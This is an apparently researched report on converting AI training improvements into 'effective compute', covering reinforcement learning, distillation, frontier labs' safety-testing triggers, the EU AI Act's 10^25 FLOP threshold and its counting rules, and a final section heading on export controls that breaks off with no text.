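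Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found a similar mixture in chess. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three choices, but it also made wrong moves more likely. It consistently raised pass@1, the share of puzzles solved in a single attempt. On pass@16, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, the larger models barely improved, and additional pre-training was often a better use of the same compute.

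The line between reliability and new ability depends partly on how many attempts an experimenter makes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that standard reinforcement learning can't reinforce an output that has no chance of appearing. But a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so the practical limit is how many outputs can be sampled. If a task has 100 steps that all have to be right, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 99 per cent, the model succeeds more than once in three. Training has only made each step more reliable, but anyone who tried the task 64 times before training and 64 times after would conclude that the model had gained a new ability.

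### When a pre-training equivalent exists

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, a pre-training equivalent probably exists, since more pre-training also makes correct solutions more likely. Shen and colleagues found that models with a lower pre-training loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. They summarised their results in a formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

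R is pass@1 on the puzzles, L is the pre-training loss, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pre-training tokens. C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a reference amount fixed at 10^20 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in C_RL therefore adds g to the score. A developer could in principle get the same increase by lowering L instead, and the formula gives the reduction needed. This makes it possible to convert between the two kinds of compute, as long as the loss has not reached its floor. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters. But every model used to fit their formula had some reinforcement learning, so the formula can't show that pre-training could replace reinforcement learning altogether.

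If reinforcement learning instead adds something new, the gain may have no finite equivalent in pre-training compute, sometimes for trivial reasons. For example, a gain from learning a test's answer format would have no equivalent if more web text never taught the model that format.

Even if post-training only elicits abilities a model already has, there may be no finite amount of pre-training that would match it, because pre-training teaches a model to imitate its text, including the mistakes. A perfect predictor of web pages would make errors about as often as the people who wrote them, unless the prompt indicated a more careful author. Such a model might be able to solve every problem in a test but still get fewer than 95 per cent of them right at the first attempt.

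A model may be able to learn from text an ability that another model gained through reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with "mid-training", which is more next-token prediction on chosen data, using the same total compute. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, mid-training on problems of that length did better than relying mainly on reinforcement learning, which was better only on longer problems. Next-token prediction could therefore match much of the gain, but it needed text containing the harder problems, which an ordinary scale-up of the original pre-training run would not have included.

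The evidence so far suggests that a finite amount of extra pre-training could match short reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of problems. The evidence is much weaker for the long training runs behind the leading models, since most of these experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Even when the compute-equivalent gain is finite, its size depends on the baseline. If a two-token cue brings the old model close to the new one, reasoning training has a gain of nearly 1 over the old model with the cue, and perhaps 10 over the old model without it.

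### Distillation and synthetic data

Some gains look like savings because the compute was used to train a different model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher", usually the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, training DistilBERT from it took another 3. That is a saving for someone who already has BERT, but someone who had no teacher and needed only the one small model would use 103 units and save nothing. Training ten such students from the same teacher would take 130 units in total, or 13 for each.

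Running the teacher also takes compute. If the teacher is ten times as large as the student and processes all the same text, it performs 20 operations for every 6 used to train the student, under the counts behind the 6ND formula. Training the student is then less than a quarter of the total, even before counting the compute that trained the teacher.

Orca is one such case in Davidson and colleagues' survey. This 13-billion-parameter model learned from explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and roughly matched ChatGPT, a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. By the survey's estimates, training GPT-4 alone took about 240 times as much compute as training Orca. Davidson and colleagues point out that the technique can't improve the largest existing models, because it needs a better model as the teacher.

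Producing synthetic data, which is text written by another model, also takes hidden compute. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimate in their joint article that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o, a stronger model, took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one called Behemoth. The joint article adds that companies use a lot of compute on reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and that the usual totals leave this out.

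Distillation can make comparisons circular. DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from an early version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which was itself based on the older DeepSeek-V2.5. V3's figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP therefore leaves out some of the compute that produced its abilities. This was one reason Epoch AI did not estimate a gain for R1 over V3.

A gain from distillation has a pre-training equivalent if the teacher was an ordinary pre-trained model, because the teacher's own training was a finite run that reached that level. If the teacher had reasoning training, it remains open whether pre-training alone could match the teacher.

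Some generated data does not depend on a stronger model. In the last row of the enhancements table, a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a computer ran the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those that worked, so the new information came from running the code. In a related experiment in which a larger model supplied the solutions, fine-tuning added 31 points when a computer had checked the solutions and 14 when it had not.

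### Progress that comes from data

Beren Millidge's main example in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* is the difference between Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 2. He considers their designs and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 does far better. He thinks matching Qwen3 with Llama 2's kind of data would take many orders of magnitude more compute, even if that data were unlimited.

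His explanation is that Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the abilities that benchmarks measure. Llama 2 would probably do better on a test about obscure forum posts from 2008, so Qwen3's compute-equivalent gain on that test would be less than 1.

Millidge also sees reasoning training as partly a result of better data. He argues that reinforcement learning began to work on language models because the models' first attempts had become good enough to earn some reward. Zhang and colleagues' results support this, since their models needed to have seen a few relevant examples in pre-training before reinforcement learning could help.

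He admits he offers little detailed evidence. Patel and Han's experiment was close to one he had proposed, and its result matched his prediction. But *Pretraining progress is mostly data* gives reasons for caution. Filtering may matter less at large scale, and many design changes were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, a benefit small experiments can't measure. The separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold, but the newest design and newest text together improved on the 2019 pair by only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

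Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or text written by paid experts, which are central to Millidge's argument. Millidge estimated in 2025 that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenues of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories. Doctors and researchers write questions with worked answers, and engineers build copies of popular websites where models can practise. When a forecaster converts the gain from this training into FLOP, much of the figure represents human work that a developer could not have obtained by buying more chips.

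## Company safety policies that used effective compute as a trigger

Starting in 2023, three leading AI companies each promised to run new tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, once their models' effective compute had grown by a set factor. Whether a company tested a model at all could therefore depend on how it converted training improvements into FLOP.

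### Twofold, fourfold, sixfold

Thorough tests for dangerous abilities are slow, because testers have to fine-tune the model, give it tools and consult outside experts. Companies don't want to repeat them for every small update, but they need to notice a dangerous ability before a model is on sale. A trigger based on effective compute was meant to show when a model had changed enough to need testing again.

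In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised tests "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". The framework did not define effective compute or give a way to measure it. In its announcement, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the company promised tests at every twofold increase "during training runs". OpenAI set no fixed interval for testing, but its safety team had to report on risks every month.

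In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024, Google chose a larger step, aiming to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It defined effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, better algorithms and compute. Google estimated that a sixfold increase would mean a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. That fits the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, under which the model would grow by a factor of √6, or about 2.4.

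Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, required a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky subjects, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order an assessment at any time.

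If effective compute grows steadily by a factor of ten a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months and a sixfold increase about nine. Anthropic's six-month time limit and Google's three-month limit would both run out first, so the compute triggers would have made a difference mainly when a company made a sudden jump.

Anthropic originally set the interval at three months. According to the policy's public log (Anthropic, 2026), the company finished one round of tests three days late and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the company had promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due, and should have committed to an assessment at least every six months.

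Tests run on schedule can still greatly underestimate a model's capabilities. Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. On some of the benchmarks in Davidson and colleagues' survey, either technique improved performance more than the fourfold increase in effective compute that was supposed to trigger a new assessment. An Anthropic employee who replied to the critic accepted that the tests had significantly underestimated the models, but thought the models were still far enough from the danger levels for this not to matter.

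### Calculating the step from loss

Anthropic defined a pre-trained model as having K times the effective compute of a baseline model if it performed as well as the baseline would have with K times the training compute. It planned to use a weighted mix of datasets, such as code and science, to track this during pre-training, but called the method an open research question and said it might choose another metric.

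A company could do the calculation with held-out text, meaning text that it keeps out of the training data. It would measure the new model's loss on this text and do a scale-up conversion along the baseline method's scaling curve. With the formula for C(L) from Gundlach and colleagues, this gives

K = ((L₁ − 1.69) / (L₂ − 1.69))^6.5

where L₁ is the baseline model's loss and L₂ the new model's. For a baseline run of 10^25 FLOP, L₁ is about 1.845. A fall of 0.016 in loss then counts as a twofold increase, 0.030 as fourfold and 0.037 as sixfold. A real company would use its own curve and its own text, but the differences would be similarly small.

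Loss is practical to track because a company can measure it easily at any point in pre-training, and can therefore stop a run partway through to test the model. It also changes smoothly, whereas a benchmark score may stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

Loss is much less useful once post-training begins. Reinforcement learning can leave a model's predictions of ordinary text unchanged or make them slightly worse. Tools and scaffolding don't change the model, so they can't change its loss. Anthropic also planned to measure effective compute during pre-training, so the measurements would have ended before any of this work began.

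### The dispute over Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it described as more capable than its previous best model, Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic said the new model had not reached the fourfold threshold, but it did not publish the calculation. People who followed the subject closely later disagreed publicly about what the company had calculated.

One commenter assumed that Anthropic had "overtrained" Sonnet more than Opus, that is, trained it on more text than is best for its size. Companies do this because a small model is cheaper to run. The commenter thought effective compute normally meant the number of operations performed multiplied by a factor for better architecture. Researchers find that factor by comparing models that each have the best balance of size and text. For example, if a modern Transformer needs a fifth of the compute of an older one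 in that comparison, the compute of every run with the modern design is multiplied by five, even if the run uses its compute inefficiently.

Another commenter thought effective compute should depend on predicted performance, so two models with the same predicted performance would have the same effective compute, however many operations each took to train.

The two readings can give opposite answers about whether a model must be tested. Suppose one model has the best balance of size and text, and another uses the same method but is a quarter of the size. Under the Chinchilla formula with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the smaller model needs about 18 times as much text to reach the same loss, so training it takes 18/4, or about 4.5, times as much compute. Under a fourfold trigger, a company that multiplies operations would have to test the smaller model, while a company that goes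 by loss would record no increase.

Anthropic's October 2024 definition favours the second reading because it refers to performance, but it came four months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release. Neither commenter knew which method Anthropic had applied to Sonnet, and one had never seen a detailed description of the company's calculations. The uncertainty made little practical difference in this case, because Anthropic's log lists Sonnet among the models whose capabilities it had assessed. But if a company had relied on the trigger to skip an assessment, outsiders could not have checked its decision.

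### A reasoning model with the same pre-training

Reasoning training creates a larger gap between measures. Suppose a company tests a model in January, and in March finishes a new version by giving the same pre-trained network a long period of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as pre-training, about the same share as for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. On benchmarks, the new version has a tenfold compute-equivalent gain, matching Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning models. Half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from longer thinking.

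| Measure | Increase | Passes 2× | Passes 4× | Passes 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the pre-trained network | 1 | No | No | No |
| Total training FLOP | 1.2 | No | No | No |
| Benchmarks, without longer thinking | 3.2 | Yes | No | No |
| Benchmarks, with longer thinking | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under its 2024 wording, Anthropic could have argued either that the new version met the fourfold condition or that it didn't. The condition referred to automated tests in risky subjects, where the new version would do much better. But the planned measurements covered only pre-training, and fine-tuning had its own condition, the six-month limit. If Anthropic relied on that limit, a full assessment would be due in July, four months after the new version was ready. Google's three-month interval would require one in April. OpenAI might have counted the first use of reasoning training as a "major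 algorithmic breakthrough", but the second or third round of the same training would be harder to count as one.

Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training improvements increase effective compute about threefold each year. At that steady rate, effective compute grows by a factor of only 1.7 in six months and takes 15 months to grow fourfold, so a six-month limit looks cautious. A tenfold jump from reasoning training would bring about two years of that growth at once.

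The estimate also helps explain another number in Anthropic's original policy. The company wanted its tests to give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below a dangerous level. Between two assessments, a model could gain almost a factor of four from pre-training and, at the estimated rate, another factor of 1.3 from three months of post-training. The combined gain is a factor of 5.3, which is within the buffer, but a six-month interval would raise it to 6.9 and exceed the buffer.

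This buffer was harder to establish than the trigger because it required a prediction about a model that did not exist yet. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that its tests in one subject were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not confidently predict that margin. It had relied on rough predictions, and considered the risk minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale. The new policy called for informal forecasts of how much better a model might do by the next round of tests. Google had similarly committed to designing tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous level.

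Anthropic also used effective compute to decide when to stop training. It promised that if a model needed stronger security than the company could provide, it would not train others with "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as having at least as much effective compute as the first model. Anthropic would check this during pre-training, so a network pre-trained with half as much effective compute would pass, and reinforcement learning could then make it more capable than the first model.

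### Why a small step is easier to defend

These problems come from the choice of measure. The implied training run is far more realistic here than in a forecast that multiplies gains over many years, because a company compares each model with the last one it tested and knows exactly how that one was made. It can train smaller models by the same method to find the slope of the scaling curve, and a run with four times the compute would be close in scale to runs it has already carried out.

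Uncertainty about a scaling curve's floor matters much less when the increase in effective compute is small. Suppose two curves have the same loss and slope at 10^25 FLOP, but one has a floor of 1.69 and the other a floor of 1.75. A company with data only from near that point could hardly tell them apart. If a new model reaches a loss of 1.815, the first curve gives a fourfold increase in effective compute and the second gives a 4.5-fold increase. If the new model reaches 1.743, the first curve gives a thousandfold increase and the second gives no value, because that loss is below its floor.

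There is also enough text for the smaller step, a fourfold increase in compute. Starting from a run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, that increase would require about 115 trillion tokens, well within the estimated stock. Because each assessment resets the baseline, the implied run never exceeds four times the compute of a model that the company has actually trained. It would require more text than the estimated stock only when the tested model had itself used about 7 × 10^27 FLOP.

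This is a good defence of effective compute for comparing successive pre-trained models. Even the tenfold gain in the example above would not require an impossible amount of text if the baseline run was small enough. The defence is weaker for post-training, because a small gap between two models doesn't mean that more training on text prediction could close it. A company can avoid this problem by comparing the models' benchmark scores directly, but then it no longer needs to convert them into compute.

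### What replaced the triggers

Google dropped its sixfold figure first. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published in February, the company promised to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show "an exceptional increase in capabilities". Google explained other changes in footnotes, including the removal of a risk category, but its description of the tests gave no reason for dropping the figure.

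The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* instead links testing to releases and post-training. A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. After later post-training runs, Google checks various versions for a "material" increase in ability, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. The framework requires another full assessment only if the increase could undermine the company's reasons for considering the model safe enough. Google would now check the reasoning model in the example when its post-training finished, even though its pre-training had not changed. Google's list of past versions still includes no reason for dropping the sixfold trigger.

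OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, removed the company's earlier trigger of a twofold increase in effective compute. The new rules cover every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and updates with unexpectedly large gains. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and experts examine some more closely. OpenAI says the first models released under these rules were o3 and o4-mini, both trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

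OpenAI's list of 12 changes does not mention the effective-compute trigger. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI explained that it could release better models more often because advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training". It used this to argue for automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases. The same fact is a good reason to stop waiting for effective compute to double, but OpenAI did not make that connection.

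OpenAI may change its safety framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework as its Astra model approached the most serious level of cyber risk. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's 1 September announcement that Astra had reached that level, still linked to the 2025 framework.

Anthropic's fourfold trigger lasted longer. The company's log lists no change to it in the two minor updates of 2025. Anthropic then describes version 3.0, from February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. The company now publishes Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models, every three to six months according to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. Version 3.3, from May 2026, refined the rules for updating the reports between publications when an individual model raises new risks. In the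 log entries for these versions, Anthropic does not mention the trigger or explain why it was replaced.

An entry from two weeks before the rewrite contains a likely explanation. Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest models had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A trigger could let the company skip unnecessary tests when models were far below the danger levels, but there were few tests left to skip once every major new model might be close to one of those levels.

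The replacements suit post-training better, but they are vaguer. Google has given no number for a "material" increase, and OpenAI has given none for a "substantial" one, so outsiders still can't check whether a test was due. Companies still use exact compute figures where the law requires them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate 2026 document on its approach to models covered by the EU AI Act, relies on legal compute thresholds. OpenAI noted there that its Preparedness Framework does not.

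## The EU AI Act's 10^25 line

The EU AI Act's compute threshold is based on the number of operations a developer's chips perform, so a company can apply it without estimating effective compute. The law presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can change the threshold as methods improve, and to do so it may need to convert those improvements into an equivalent amount of compute.

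### The presumption and its exceptions

The Act classifies models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" if they have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, provides for benchmarks and other technical tools to establish this. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, without requiring benchmarks first.

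The European Commission will base its enforcement of the rule on its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), though they don't bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the line or will cross it. Since companies reserve chips for a large run well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before pre-training begins.

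In its notification, a company can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. It has to supply evidence, such as benchmark scores or, for an unfinished model, forecasts from scaling curves. These forecasts predict a score from the planned number of operations, so they don't involve a hypothetical training run using an older method. The Commission won't accept safety measures as grounds for an exception, and the company's obligations apply while the Commission decides.

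The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far it exceeds the line. In 2023, the developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4, would have had a weak case that it was not among the most advanced. The case would be much more plausible in late 2026, when the model's training compute would be about a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

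The Commission may also designate a model below the line as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists the criteria it must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the number of business and individual users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) develops the last of these into a measure of how widely people use a model. The Commission could therefore designate a small model with unusually good methods without having to work out its compute equivalent.

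### What the count includes

As a general rule, a company should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The simplest way is to multiply chips by time:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed achieved in practice. The Commission's worked examples use 989 trillion operations a second for an H100 and a share of 50 per cent. At those figures, 10,000 H100s reach the line in about 23 days. A company can also count operations from the model's design, for example with the 6ND formula. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, and the estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent.

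| Use of compute | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including text the company discards | Yes |
| Training older models whose weights (parameters) the new model incorporates | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
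| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Research experiments that only teach the company's staff something | No |

Excluding research compute makes the count easier to check, but it also omits the work that produces better algorithms. If a company used 10^26 FLOP on experiments and found a way to train an excellent model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, only the 9 × 10^24 would count. The count also excludes the compute a finished model uses to answer questions, so letting the model think longer does not raise the total.

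Training after release counts if the same company does it, because the Commission treats everything that follows a large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses a fifth as much for reinforcement learning. The total becomes 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission.

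The outcome differs if another company does the reinforcement learning. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Reinforcement learning that uses a fifth falls below that threshold, so neither company would appear to have to notify, even though the finished model is the same. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero also used only about a fifth, so the threshold could miss some of the most important modifications. The Commission calls the threshold only indicative, since the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. It also expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present.

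If the second company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### A distilled model near the line

Distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher, shows how much these rules matter. Suppose a company used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a 1-trillion-parameter teacher on 20 trillion tokens. It then uses 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a 100-billion-parameter student on 12 trillion tokens. The teacher generated 2 trillion tokens of text for the student, and the company discarded half of them.

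Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the text took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the text is private, all of this compute counts and the student's total is 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the line. Counting only the text that the company kept would have given a total of 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, below the line. The teacher's training doesn't count, although it took more than ten times as much compute as everything else together.

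| How the student learns from the teacher | Student's total (FLOP) | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|
| From text that is publicly accessible | 7.2 × 10^24 | No |
| From private text | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| From the teacher's probabilities for all 12 trillion tokens, with no text by the teacher | 3.1 × 10^25 | Probably |
| From private text, starting with part of the teacher's weights | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |

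The first row suggests a way around the rule. Read literally, the guidelines would let the company bring its student below the line by publishing the teacher's text. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public text because such text may be indistinguishable from other public data. That is a good reason to exclude it for a developer who finds the text online, but a poor one for the company that generated it.

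In the third row, the teacher processes all of the student's training text. The guidelines don't list this case, but under the general rule on compute that contributes to capabilities, the teacher's compute would probably count, and it alone would exceed the line. In the last row, the student incorporates weights from the teacher, so the compute used to train those weights also counts.

For the student with private text, an estimate of 8.7 × 10^24 would be within the 30 per cent margin of the true total. It would comply with the guidelines if it was the company's best judgement, and the company would then have no reason to notify.

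If the company kept the teacher in-house, it might try to leave the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP out of any notification. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others.

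These calculations count only operations that chips actually performed, so none of them includes a compute-equivalent gain. They do require awkward choices about which operations belong to which model.

### Which conversion an update would need

Article 51 also says the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts, which are rules it can make without a new law, to amend the threshold "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The article gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments that might require this, but does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down.

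One possible aim is to keep covering every model as capable as one that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023, when the EU's legislators agreed on the Act. This requires a scale-down conversion, which the Commission could test. Researchers would choose a 2023 model trained with about that much compute, train a series of models with current methods, and find the one that matched it on agreed tests with the least compute. Runs of 10^23, 3 × 10^23, 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP would together take less than half the compute of one 10^25 FLOP run. At the Commission's assumed speed, 1,000 H100s could complete them in about three and a half months. If the researchers could use only published methods, the result would be an upper limit, because a leading company might need less compute.

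Conversely, the methods of 2023 would need more compute to match a leading model of today, such as GPT-6 Astra, which used 10^27 FLOP. If progress was threefold a year for three years, the equivalent is 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, which is also the most that the estimated stock of text supports. If progress was tenfold a year, the equivalent is 10^30 FLOP. That figure is in the undefined range under the original Chinchilla constants, and the shortage of text inflates it under the later ones. Another year of tenfold progress would put it in the undefined range under all of them. The part of the gain that comes from reasoning training might have no pre-training equivalent.

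The Commission would need this scale-up figure only if it expressed the threshold in 2023-equivalent FLOP. Article 51 counts "computation used for its training", so doing so would require changing what the threshold measures, not just its number.

The legal definition supports another aim, which is to follow the frontier. The Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" to change as models improve. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise describes the group as the most advanced models "at that point in time". The reference to hardware also fits this aim better. More efficient chips make operations cheaper, which leads to larger runs, and that is a reason to raise a line that tracks the frontier. It is no reason to move a line that tracks a fixed capability, because the chips don't change what a model learns from 10^25 operations.

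The two aims give very different thresholds for December 2026.

| What the line tracks | Assumption | New line (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| What 10^25 FLOP could achieve in 2023 | Methods improve 1.57-fold a year | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| What 10^25 FLOP could achieve in 2023 | Methods improve threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| What 10^25 FLOP could achieve in 2023 | Methods improve tenfold a year | 10^22 |
| The frontier | A tenth of the largest run | 10^26 |
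| The frontier | Half of the largest run, about the line's position relative to GPT-4 | 5 × 10^26 |

The 10^22 figure is a reason to be cautious about the tenfold rate. The Commission's rough test for whether a model is general-purpose is 10^23 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^22 would classify as dangerous some models that the Commission does not normally consider general-purpose. Either the tenfold rate overstates progress at this scale, or compute has become a very poor guide to capability.

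If the line is to follow the frontier, it still has to allow for better methods. The Commission could set it from the size of the largest runs alone if every developer's methods improved equally, because the models with the most compute would then remain the most capable. But GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute, so it would have fallen below a line set at half of Grok 4's compute and above one set at a tenth. The relevant conversion is therefore the difference in efficiency between current developers, which the Commission can estimate from existing models.

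*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, recommended a line of this kind. (The 2024 paper that proposed a safety buffer has the same main title.) The study favours using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advises against tracking a fixed level of capability as algorithms improve. It recommends raising the line to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, and suggests that the Commission could set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. With GPT-6 Astra as the largest run, that rule also gives 10^26.

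The study accepts that better algorithms are a reason to lower the line. It also gives two reasons to raise it, which are that society may adapt to a given level of capability and that regulators can examine only so many models. It calls experiments on algorithmic efficiency prohibitively expensive, but raises the possibility that the authorities could fund a few targeted ones. The scale-down test above would be a good candidate, because even if the Commission wanted to follow the frontier, it would benefit from knowing what models below the line could do.

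### How many models have crossed it

The Commission wrote in its 2024 explanation that a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to cross the 10^25 line in the following months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Reliable counts are harder to find. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives a total of more than 30 in May 2026. The number comes second-hand from a report on Epoch AI's data, and the page labels the evidence weak. Another page on the same site gives 12. Counting is difficult partly because a list of products might include five versions that the Commission would treat as a single model, since they share one pre-training run. Many companies also keep their training compute secret.

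The growth of training runs makes a large increase in the line likely in any case. If a developer's largest run takes 10^24 FLOP and grows four- to fivefold a year, the JRC study's rate for notable models, it will reach the line in about a year and a half. Raising the line tenfold would offset only that much growth, which is a strong argument for reviewing the line regularly or setting it by formula.

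### The line in late 2026

Most public pressure has been to raise the line. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, reported that France wanted an update before the rules for these models began to apply in August 2025. France and Germany then pushed for a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. That concern doesn't depend on any estimate of algorithmic progress. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that independent experts who had helped draft the risk sections of the EU's code of practice for these models also asked for an increase.

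The Commission has moved slowly. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* described an internal list that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but set aside new criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to a change.

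The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the 10^25 line. Article 51 still has that figure and shows no amendment in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

These rules have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters.

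The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 30 models are above the line, that is about one person per model, not counting the work of checking rebuttals and looking for smaller models to designate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

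## Export controls and proposed caps on training runs

US export controls aim to keep advanced AI, and the chips needed to train it, away from rival states. Some researchers want governments to go further and ban training runs above a certain size. Both kinds of limit weaken as methods improve, because a rival or a rule-breaker needs less compute each year to repeat what the leaders have done. This decline is a scale-down conversion, so researchers can measure it on existing models.

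### Controls on chips and controls on weights

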